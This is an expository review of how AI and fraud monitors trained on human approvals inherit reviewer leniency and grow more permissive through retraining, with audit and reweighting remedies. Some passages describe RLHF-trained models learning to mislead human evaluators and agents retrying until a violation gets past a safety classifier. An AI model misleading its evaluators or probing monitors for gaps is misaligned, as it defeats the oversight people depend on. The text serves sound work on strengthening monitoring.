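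Developers usually write these rules to stop being interrupted by prompts, so the rules should not be read as considered judgements about what is safe. When Yan asked people to set rules before the agent had done anything, and so before they had sat through any prompts, they chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114. The two groups are not directly comparable, because Yan's participants were not developers and their categories covered sensitive matters such as private data.

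Because of saved rules, logs can also include allowed actions that no person reviewed. If a developer approves one Python command, saves the rule, and the agent then runs 500 more, the log may list 501 allowed actions, only one of which a person reviewed. Anyone who trains a monitor on such a log should exclude the actions that a rule allowed, just as a bank should not treat an uninvestigated transaction as cleared.

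When a user switches to auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends broad rules that would let arbitrary programs run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach its classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a tool that formats code, and restores the broad ones when the user leaves auto mode.

### Predicting what a user will permit

Wu and colleagues trained a model on people's decisions about sharing data, and it matched their choices 85.1% of the time. They counted only "always share" and "never share" as answers, which left 7,563 decisions. Of these, 5,244 granted access, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without a history of the user's choices, the model was right slightly less often than that (66.9%), so its advantage came from learning each person's habits.

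All these scores measure only agreement with the users. To measure over-sharing, Wu and colleagues had already worked out which data each tool needed, so they could also have scored the predictions against what each task required. People granted unnecessary access to the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of cases. When they mistakenly believed that data were needed, they shared them about 78% of the time.

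The model also received recommendations based on the choices of similar users. It tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong, so a careful user could end up with permissions based on the choices of less careful users.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a monitor trained on approvals of agents' actions. It presents a prototype coding agent with a small classifier that decides when to consult the developer. The classifier uses 13 facts about each proposed change, including its size, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. It adjusts its weights after every decision. Changes that score above 0.90 go through silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go through with a note, and only those below 0.20 prompt the developer. Five approvals of changes to a file make later prompts about that file less likely.

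In the tests, Hedwig also inferred that a developer who approved at least 90% of changes wanted fewer interruptions. The average Claude Code user's approval rate, 97%, is above that threshold. If that user approves out of habit, Hedwig would wrongly treat the approvals as a sign of trust and give the user fewer chances to catch a problem.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented histories of a cautious developer and a permissive one, and used a language model to judge which of 11 changes each would have wanted to see. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that the judge selected and two others. For the permissive one, the judge selected none, but Hedwig still asked about four. Those four prompts count as errors because the standard is again the developer's preference. They may be an advantage for safety, since Hedwig is designed to keep asking about some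 structural changes however often the developer has approved them. It also enforces fixed prohibitions separately, so approvals can't weaken them.

### Reward models

Developers of language models have trained on human approval for years. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

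1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward model inherits its reviewers' mistakes, as a learned monitor does. If people often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will score the confident one higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view above a correct answer.

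The further training makes such mistakes more harmful, because the language model gets higher rewards the more often its answers exploit the reward model's mistakes. A monitor that wrongly trusts supplier transfers, by comparison, does harm only when a bad transfer comes along. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

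If a company trained an agent to avoid its monitor's objections, the agent could also learn which violations the monitor lets through. Even without such training, an agent that keeps trying may find a violation that gets through. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past a classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and both Claude Code and Codex instruct a blocked agent to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block. Claude Code also returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row, and OpenAI stops Codex after repeated denials and watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

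## Whether retraining makes a monitor more permissive

A monitor trained once on lenient approvals stays equally lenient. If it passes 20% of violations today, it will pass 20% in five years, provided the cases stay the same. But most organisations retrain their monitors because their staff, software and rules change. The old monitor selected the cases that reviewers saw, so it affects the records used to train the new one. Monitors can therefore become more lenient from one version to the next even if no reviewer does.

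### An illustrative model

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 violations occur at an organisation each year. At first, reviewers look at every case. They confirm 80% of the violations and never stop an acceptable case by mistake. The first monitor is trained on their decisions and catches 80% of violations. From then on, reviewers see only the cases that the monitor flags, and the organisation records all the others as "acceptable". Each year it trains a new monitor on the latest year's records, and that monitor catches the same share of violations as those records correctly label.

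In its first year, the monitor flags 800 violations and reviewers confirm 640 of them. The other 360 violations enter the record as acceptable, 160 because a reviewer passed them and 200 because nobody looked. The second monitor therefore catches 640, of which reviewers confirm 512. If r is the share that reviewers confirm and c(n) is the catch rate of version n, then

c(n + 1) = r × c(n).

The monitor's catch rate falls from 80% in the first version to 64%, 51% and 41% in the next three, and to 11% by the tenth. The reviewers' tolerance stays at 20% throughout, but the retraining loop applies it again at every version.

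The organisation would struggle to notice the monitor becoming more permissive. Every violation marked in its records is one the monitor caught, so the monitor's recall on those records is always 100%. Confirmed violations fall from 800 to 640 to 512, but they would also fall if staff were breaking the rule less often.

The decline stops if reviewers also check a random tenth of the unflagged cases. In the first year, 200 violations go unflagged, so the sample contains about 20, and reviewers confirm 16. Each sampled case stands for ten, so the 16 count as 160. Adding the 640 confirmed among flagged cases makes 800, and the next monitor again catches 80%. These audits would also bring a monitor that had already declined back to 80% in one step. They can't raise it further, to the written standard, because the auditors are as lenient as the original reviewers.

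Stricter auditors help less than one might expect. If auditors confirm a share a of the violations in the random sample, the catch rate settles at

a ÷ (1 − r + a).

With perfect auditors (a = 1), this is only 0.83, because reviewers still pass a fifth of the flagged violations. To do better, the auditors would also have to recheck flagged cases that reviewers approved.

Reviewers may also become more lenient over time. The last two columns of the table show the results if reviewers confirm 80% of the violations they see for the first version's training data, then 75%, 70% and 65% for the next three versions.

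| Version | Constant reviewers, no random sample | Constant reviewers, random sample | Increasingly lenient reviewers, no random sample | Increasingly lenient reviewers, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The monitor becomes more lenient only as fast as its reviewers do when the random sample is used, but its catch rate falls by two-thirds over three retrainings without it.

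### When the decline slows or stops

The decline is steep partly because the organisation discards old records. If it keeps every year's data and trains on all of it, the first four versions have catch rates of 0.80, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.64, and the rate takes about forty versions to fall to 0.41.

It also depends on the monitor catching exactly the share of violations marked in its data. A monitor with a fixed threshold often behaves differently, because it flags or passes all cases that look the same. Suppose every case of some kind is a violation and reviewers confirm 80% of them. The monitor scores them at 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all. Reviewers then see them all again, so the next version gives the same score and the catch rate doesn't decline. If reviewers confirm only 40%, the first monitor passes them all, and later versions can't get any worse.

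If the company that trained a monitor on its file transfers retrained it, the monitor would still flag only transfers to new recipients. But the encrypted transfers and the supplier transfers, which used to have slightly different scores, would now both score 0, because the company had stored them all as acceptable without review. No threshold could then separate the two groups. Even if reviewers became strict about suppliers again, they could not stop supplier transfers, because the monitor would never flag them.

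A steady decline is more likely if managers base each year's alert limit on the number of violations confirmed the year before. If reviewers confirm 640 violations and managers then allow 640 alerts, next year's reviewers can confirm at most 640, and each alert they dismiss lowers the limit for the year after. U.S. Bank based its alert limits on staffing instead.

### Theorems about retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the data used to judge them. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the data that the previous model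 produced:

θ(t + 1) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(t)).

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl without sharp edges or flat stretches, and the data must not react too strongly to the model. If ε measures that reaction, β the smoothness and γ the minimum curvature of the bowl, convergence requires

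ε < γ ÷ β.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so each retrained model predicts the opposite of the one before it.

Retraining can converge on a bad monitor. In the illustrative model without audits, each retraining multiplies the catch rate by 0.8, so the catch rate converges to zero. A monitor that flags nothing produces a record with no violations, and training on that record produces another monitor that flags nothing. This monitor is performatively optimal, since it makes no mistakes on the record it creates. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but being close to optimal doesn't make a monitor good when the labels are wrong. Their theory also assumes that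 the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true if reviewers' standards are changing.

Other theoretical work suggests that good results on recorded outcomes can mislead. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, give conditions under which a repeatedly retrained model's errors either shrink towards zero or spread without limit. Errors can shrink because the data have come to match the model, so smaller errors don't prove that the model has improved.

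Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a narrower problem that is closer to an approval record. The cases stay the same, and only the labels change. In each round, people label m new cases and the current model labels k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that the share of any given answer in a model's output differs from the share in its training data by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto call this property consistent calibration. If δ does not grow as the data accumulate, they prove that the total drift from the original human labels is at most

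δ × (m + k) ÷ m.

If people label one new case in five and δ is 2 percentage points, the drift cannot exceed 10 points, however many times the organisation retrains. The formula sets no limit if people label none of the new cases.

The theorem applies only if the human-labelled cases come from the same distribution as the original data. A random sample of all cases meets this condition, but a set of only flagged cases doesn't, however many the reviewers label. The theorem limits how far a monitor drifts from the original human labels, not from the truth. It can therefore show that the monitor stays close to its first reviewers' leniency, but not that retraining corrects that leniency.

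Taori and Hashimoto use the example of photographs of health workers who could be doctors or nurses to explain the role of calibration. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always chooses the more likely answer will label everyone a nurse, and the next set of data will be more skewed. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the proportion stable. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 resembles the first model because it also follows the majority.

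They then simulated the loop with real learning algorithms. In one experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, the model labelled the gender of people in pictures of activities that the data associated with women. About 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model labelled 90% of people female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Most of the increase came from the initial training, before any model-made labels were added to the data.

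The loop can also reduce a trait. One language model's completions were less toxic than its training text, and under one method of generating text, the loop reduced the share of toxic completions further, from 14.5% to 11.5%. Similarly, whether a monitor's first version is too lenient or too strict may matter more than how many times it is retrained.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) proves the theorem that most directly predicts growing permissiveness, which applies when people adapt to the model. Suppose, for example, that a college admissions model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, and many applicants improve their applications just enough to reach that level. About half of those applicants are qualified, but the model labels them all "qualified". The next model trains on those labels and becomes more permissive.

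Under their assumptions, Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises with every retraining. If human labels are scarce enough compared with the model's own, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments on real, semi-synthetic and synthetic data, acceptance tended to approach 100% when the model supplied 20 labels for each human one. The share of applicants who were actually qualified could fall at the same time. The process stabilised when the model labelled applicants at the cut-off as "qualified" only half of the time, which matched their real chance of being qualified.

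Staff who learn what a monitor lets through could have a similar effect. Applicants in Xie and Zhang's model make real improvements, but an employee might only disguise a forbidden transfer. The monitor's labels would then be wrong more often than the labels given to those applicants.

### Simulations with patient records

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a retraining loop with about 31,000 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Their model predicted which patients would die, and about 10% of them did. If a model wrongly predicts death and doctors trust it, they may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The researchers imitated this by changing a survivor's label to "died" whenever the model wrongly predicted death and a simulated clinician believed it.

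The model started with a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the survivors. When clinicians always trusted it, the rate kept rising as the model was updated. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to bring the rate back to 20%, but they used the corrupted labels to do it. For a simple linear model, the AUROC stayed stable because the ranking of patients barely changed, so a team that watched only the AUROC would have missed the rising false-positive rate.

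Here the loop led to more false alarms, which for a monitor would mean becoming stricter. The direction depends on which mistakes can change the labels. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient is treated and dies anyway, so the record correctly shows a death. The direction reverses for a monitor whose unflagged cases count as acceptable, because its missed violations are recorded as acceptable, while reviewers can correct its false alarms.

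*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) states that its results hold symmetrically if false negatives change the labels instead. This makes sense, because swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the mathematics. But the size of the effect may differ, because violations are usually rare. If 1% of cases are violations and the monitor misses a fifth of them, only 0.2% of all labels are wrong, but a fifth of the violations are labeled acceptable.

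In the 2022 simulations, frequent retraining was also more harmful when old data were discarded. On an income dataset, frequent updates made the model much worse when it trained only on a moving window of recent data, but the number of updates made no significant difference when it kept all earlier data. An organisation may prefer recent data because its rules have changed, but those data also contain the most labels shaped by its own monitor.

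More flexible models lost accuracy faster when the initial error rate was high. A network with four hidden layers lost much more than the simplest model because it could fit the false labels more closely. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but those models had extensive prior knowledge, whereas the networks in this simulation had only the records to learn from.

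In the 2020 simulations, false positives rose more slowly when clinicians followed the model only part of the time. In 2022, Adam and colleagues compared two models that initially added about the same number of false labels. One had a 20% false-positive rate, but people corrected half of its errors at random, while the other had a 10% rate and no corrections. The first deteriorated less, probably because random corrections reach every kind of error, whereas lowering the false-positive rate with a stricter threshold removes only errors near the cut-off.

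On a credit dataset, none of the three automated methods tested could find the labels that the loop had corrupted any better than chance. One of the most effective remedies was to exclude from retraining every new case for which the model had predicted death. The equivalent for a monitor would be to exclude unflagged cases that nobody had checked.

Even a correct prediction can produce a misleading label. Suppose a monitor blocks 100 fraudulent payments before anyone loses money. If engineers label payments by whether they caused a loss, they will label all 100 harmless, and a monitor retrained on those labels may let similar payments through. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for risk scores that already guide interventions. Replacing such a score with one trained on the resulting outcomes leads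 to wrong estimates of risk.

### A laboratory test with people

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how people would react to the model. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested real people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53% of all sets.

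The researchers trained an image-recognition model on the participants' 5,000 answers, which were right only 63% of the time. The model chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. When they trained the same kind of model on correct labels instead, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias.

Inconsistent labels seem to explain why the bias grew. When the researchers switched 3% of correct labels to "more sad", a model trained on them had a bias of only 3 percentage points. A model trained on random labels with the same small bias towards "more sad" called every set "more sad". When the faces don't help predict the labels, a model matches the data best by always choosing the more common label. Fatigue could therefore make a monitor exaggerate its reviewers' shared leniency, because random mistakes make the details of a case less useful for predicting their decisions.

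A new group of participants first judged the faces on their own and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the biased model's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answers, before they saw the model's, became more biased, averaging 56.3% "more sad" over the whole session and 61.4% in the last block. When people learned from other people's answers instead of the model's, the bias did not grow in the same way.

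This experiment is good evidence for both halves of the loop, because a model exaggerated people's bias and people then learned the exaggerated bias from the model. But it did not include training a second model on the new answers, so it cannot show whether the bias would have kept growing. The task was also a hard perceptual judgement with no clear evidence to check, whereas a reviewer who finds customer data in an unencrypted file has a firmer basis for disagreeing with a monitor.

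One common safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the monitor's verdict. But Glickman and Sharot measured such first answers and found that they still became more biased over time. Reviewers who routinely see the verdict afterwards might therefore become as lenient as the monitor. The effect can also help, since participants who worked with an accurate model made better judgements.

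### Evidence from real use

No published record appears to show a deployed monitor becoming more permissive from version to version because of its training data. To show this, an organisation would have to compare versions against a fixed reference standard and rule out deliberate changes to the rules or the threshold.

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described feedback loops of this kind as noted in predictive policing but not yet observed in healthcare. The policing research that Adam and colleagues discuss is a mathematical model by Ensign and colleagues (2018). In the model, if police patrol wherever they have already discovered crime, all patrols eventually go to the area that started with slightly more crime.

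A closer real example is the property website Zillow, which publishes house price estimates. Malik (2020), as cited in Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper, found that these estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after overestimates. This is evidence that a deployed model can distort the data it learns from, but Zillow's model estimated prices and did not enforce a rule.

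There is also evidence that retraining can work well. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used data from many hospitals to test a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A fixed version became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic and set off their alarm, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This is probably because the labels recorded what happened to patients rather than a judgment by the model or a reviewer, although preventive treatment could still affect the outcome.

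SmartCDS, the vaccine reminder system, retrained daily on clinicians' responses, which makes it more like a monitor trained on approvals. But its pilot lasted only six weeks and did not measure whether successive versions hid more reminders that patients needed. Few organisations have collected the data that would show whether monitors become more permissive, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that they don't.

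### Complaints, incidents and penalties

Outside information can keep the catch rate from falling to zero. Suppose victims report a share h of the violations that the illustrative monitor misses, and the organisation corrects those labels before retraining. The catch rate then becomes

c(n + 1) = 0.8 × c(n) + h × (1 − c(n)).

It settles at h ÷ (0.2 + h), where h is the share of misses that victims report. That is 0.60 if they report 30% and 0.33 if they report 10%. Card fraud should therefore be less vulnerable than money laundering, where h is close to zero. This is an average, though, and the result can differ by type of violation. If customers report stolen money but nobody reports an unencrypted file, the retrained monitor could still catch theft but stop catching unencrypted files.

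Complaints can also make a monitor more lenient. If a platform corrects its labels only after appeals against removals, retraining will remove false alarms but not missed violations. The monitor became stricter in Pombal and colleagues' simulation, where the bank discovered only the violations it had missed.

After a serious incident, investigators may re-examine old approvals and change the records, and reviewers may stop cases they would have passed a month earlier. This stricter review may not last. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, following another long run of accepted damage. A penalty can have a similar effect but may come late. U.S. Bank had limited its alerts since 2004 and paid its penalty in 2018. A monitor retrained every year would have gone through more than a dozen versions in that time.

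### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article does not require a particular method, such as random audits.

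The rule clearly covers a high-risk system that updates itself every day. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a developer trains a new version every few months and releases it separately. The Act also doesn't define "biased output", so a company could argue that leniency towards familiar suppliers is an ordinary error.

Many of the monitors discussed here may fall outside the rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, and it does not include ordinary content moderation or reviewing a coding agent's commands. It does include systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a company that used its file-transfer monitor to assess employees might have to comply.

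Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

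## Measuring and correcting inherited tolerance

An organisation can start checking whether its monitor has inherited its reviewers' leniency by having people judge a sample of old cases again, without waiting for a legal deadline.

### Judging old approvals again

In a blind re-review, staff draw a random sample of past cases and hide the original decision, the reviewer's name and everything that happened afterwards. They then ask new judges to apply the written rule. The sample should include cases that reviewers stopped, because judges who saw only approvals could guess the original decision.

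Suppose a company's reviewers approved 9,600 of 10,000 cases and stopped 400. The judges find 9 violations in a sample of 300 approvals and 90 in a sample of 100 stopped cases. At those rates, the reviewers passed about 288 violations and stopped about 360, so their tolerance was 288/648, or 0.44. Because the judges found only 9 violations in the approval sample, the true share among all approvals could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%, which puts the tolerance between 0.27 and 0.60.

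Blinding removes the influence of the first decision but not of habits that the judges share with the reviewers, so it helps to choose judges from outside the team. Judges also need to see any facts that could justify an exception, or they will count it as leniency.

Open discussion can be a faster way to find out why people override alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty experts reviewed the most overridden alerts and, for several of them, blamed the overrides on poor design. Staff dismissed one reminder to check a patient's home medications 99% of the time, in 299,523 cases over six months. It appeared whenever a physician opened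 the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

Labelling those 299,523 overrides as tolerated violations would be badly wrong. But the panel's review could only find faulty alerts, not measure tolerance, because the panel knew that staff had rejected the alerts and it did not judge individual patients.

Comparing reviewers with each other is cheaper, because it needs no new judgements. If a company assigns cases at random, every reviewer gets about the same share of violations. If they also stop acceptable cases equally often, the difference between two reviewers' approval rates is

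p × (difference in tolerance),

where p is the share of cases that are violations. When p is 5%, approval rates of 97% and 99% imply that the reviewers' tolerances differ by 0.4.

Few organisations assign cases at random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, give the example of a child-abuse hotline, where staff on different shifts receive different kinds of calls. To compare periods, a manager can slip old cases into today's queue. If reviewers now approve cases that the team stopped in 2023 under the same rule, their standard has changed. Comparing reviewers or periods cannot reveal leniency that every reviewer has had all along.

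### Planted cases and a fixed test set

Planted violations measure tolerance more directly because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. It can give the same violations to reviewers and the monitor, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. About 80 planted violations in each period would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4.

The measured tolerance depends on which violations the organisation plants. If they are obvious, reviewers will seem stricter than they are, and the test can't cover kinds of violation that no one has thought of. Planting too many could also make reviewers expect violations and check more carefully than usual, so the test would underestimate their normal tolerance. Engineers need to keep the reviewers' answers to planted cases out of the training data, or correct those answers first.

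To compare versions of a monitor, an organisation needs a fixed set of test cases that careful judges have labelled from the written rule and that engineers never use for training. It should test every version at the threshold operators will use, because a monitor can rank cases as well as before and still let more through if someone has raised the threshold.

Two versions of a monitor can catch nearly the same number of violations but miss different kinds. Suppose version 4 catches 400 of 500 violations and version 5 catches 390 of the same 500. Version 5 may have caught 20 that version 4 missed, and missed 30 that version 4 caught. If 27 of those 30 were transfers to suppliers, the monitor has become more lenient about suppliers.

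A fixed set also goes out of date. When the rule changes, someone has to relabel the set and score the old versions again. When new kinds of violation appear, adding them as a separate, dated batch rather than mixing them in keeps the old comparison valid.

### Random audits

Planted cases and test sets contain violations that somebody already recognises. A random audit, in which people carefully review a random sample of the cases the monitor let through, can find others.

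If auditors check n cases and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 cases this is about 1%. If the monitor cleared 50,000 cases, as many as 500 could be violations. If it correctly flagged another 500, it may have missed half of all violations.

Suppose that 2% of the 50,000 cleared cases, or 1,000, are violations. An audit of 300 should find about six, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2%. The audit is therefore very likely to reveal the problem, but it gives only a rough estimate of its size. Six violations in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 370 to 2,150 cases.

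A small audit can easily miss a rare kind of violation. If 50 of the 50,000 cleared cases belong to a new scam, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. Auditors can take extra cases from the kinds they suspect, but the result won't be typical of everything the monitor cleared. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests had this limitation.

This arithmetic assumes that auditors recognise every violation. If they miss half, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the true rate is probably below 2%.

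### How old the evidence can be

Audit results also lose value with age, because the cases keep changing after the auditors have looked. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a test for deciding when a fraud team may let a model approve payments without human review. The team audits a random share of cases, waits for the true answers to arrive, and automates approval below a given score only if

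U + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ the risk limit.

U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate in the audited cases. L is the most the team thinks the error rate could rise per day, and the team must choose L before looking at the errors.

In one run on online payments, the team would have had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, with 85 errors. U was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the test allowed automatic approval if nothing had changed since the audits. It would not have done so if the team thought the error rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

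Older evidence also increases the number of audits required. Suppose a team tests one score threshold at 95% confidence, with an error rate limit of 2%, and finds no errors. It needs 149 audits if it assumes no change, 299 if it reserves half of the limit for possible change, and 598 if it reserves three-quarters. If possible change uses up the whole limit, no number of audits is enough.

Deng simulated the audits on four public datasets. The table gives the average share of cases that the test allowed a model to decide alone. Each column assumes a different cap on how much the error rate could rise per period, expressed as a fraction of the risk limit.

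| Dataset (length of a period) | No rise | Rise of 1% | Rise of 2.5% | Rise of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (a day) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Card payments (an hour) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (a time step) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Account applications (a month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The account applications hardly changed because their audits were recent and the error rate was far below the limit. How long audit evidence remains valid therefore varies with how far the error rate was below the limit at the last audit and how quickly the organisation thinks it could rise. Deng proves that past audits alone cannot establish how quickly it could rise, because the same evidence is compatible with a current error rate of 0% or 100% unless someone limits how fast the rate can change.

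More auditing can reduce the total amount of human review. For the online payments, with answers arriving after three days, people had to review 27.0% of cases when the team audited 5% of them and 23.2% when it audited 10%, because the extra evidence allowed enough automation to outweigh the added audits. At a 30% audit rate, the audits added so much work that people reviewed 37.6% of cases.

These simulations used the datasets' fraud labels as the auditors' answers, so the auditors were never lenient. If real auditors shared the reviewers' leniency, automation could pass the test on audit evidence that was recent and plentiful but wrong.

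### Separating inherited misses from ordinary errors

An audit can show that a monitor misses violations, but not why. To find out, an organisation can compare the monitor's misses with the reviewers' misses for each kind of case. It can then train a second monitor on corrected labels, keeping the inputs, method and threshold the same.

The table does this for the company that forbids unencrypted transfers of customer files. The last row adds an invented group, files sent through a chat app. No reviewer saw these files, and the company stored them as acceptable.

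| Kind of transfer | Violations reviewers missed | Missed by the monitor trained on approvals | Missed by the monitor trained on corrected labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, to a new recipient | 25% | 0% | 0% | No misses to explain |
| Unencrypted, to a long-standing supplier | 90% | 100% | 0% | Reviewers' leniency |
| Encrypted, but too weakly | 25% | 100% | 100% | Ordinary model error |
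| Sent through a chat app | No decisions | 100% | 0% | Cases nobody reviewed |

If the monitor misses a kind of violation that reviewers usually caught, as with weak encryption, the cause is probably ordinary error. If both miss it, the cause may be leniency, but a well-disguised file could also get past a strict reviewer and a well-trained model. The second monitor catches the 320 supplier violations that the first one missed, so those misses came from the labels.

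To run this comparison, the company only needs to relabel a random sample of each kind, as long as it tests both monitors on other cases.

### Reweighting cases that few people examined

The chat-app row needs a different correction from the supplier row because there is no lenient decision to undo. Reweighting, the usual remedy for selective labels, gives more weight to reviewed cases that had little chance of being reviewed. If a company sends a random 5% of cleared cases to reviewers, each of those cases counts as twenty cleared cases.

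In a simulation from *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022), a model's true AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, was 0.84. The estimated AUROC was 0.68 when mostly hard cases had labels and 0.91 when mostly easy ones did. Weighting brought both estimates back to 0.84.

They then trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of laboratory tests, and simulated software that advised doctors not to order tests with predictable results. If doctors followed the advice, the easy cases disappeared from the data and the measured AUROC fell by up to 20%, although the model had not changed, so a hospital might have scrapped a working tool. When the software withheld its advice in randomly chosen cases and the researchers weighted those cases accordingly, the estimates matched the true performance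 on average.

The method works only if every kind of case has some chance of being examined and the organisation knows that chance. When the chance is small, the estimates become erratic, because a single violation found among cases with a 1% chance of being examined counts as a hundred. Random checks also take up the time of investigators who have to catch today's fraud. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that no real fraud team could practically choose all its cases at random. With 100 checks a day and fraud in 0.2% of transactions, a team doing so would find about one fraud every five days.

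Reweighting corrects for which cases people examined, but it doesn't correct their decisions. Corbin and colleagues used laboratory results as labels, which don't depend on a reviewer's standards. But if a lenient reviewer approves a violation in the random 5% sample, reweighting counts that mistake twenty times.

### Learning which reviewers to believe

If reviewers differ in how lenient they are, engineers can treat their approvals differently. Suppose 10% of cases are violations and nobody stops an acceptable one. After an approval, the chance that the case is a violation is

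pt ÷ (pt + 1 − p).

Suppose 10% of actions are unacceptable, and a reviewer approves every acceptable action and a fraction t of the unacceptable ones. The probability that an approved action is unacceptable is then 1.1% if the reviewer's tolerance (t) is 0.1, and 6.3% if it is 0.6. Engineers can train the monitor on these probabilities instead of labelling every approval "acceptable".

Estimating each reviewer's tolerance requires planted cases or a re-review, because the approval record alone doesn't show whether a reviewer who rejects more cases is catching more violations or stopping more harmless cases. Each reviewer also needs separate estimates for different kinds of case, since someone who is strict about strangers may be lenient about suppliers.

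De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a prediction depends on particular experts. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then calculate how each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. A confident prediction that depends on one or two experts may reflect their personal habits, but if it hardly changes whoever gets more weight, the experts probably agree.

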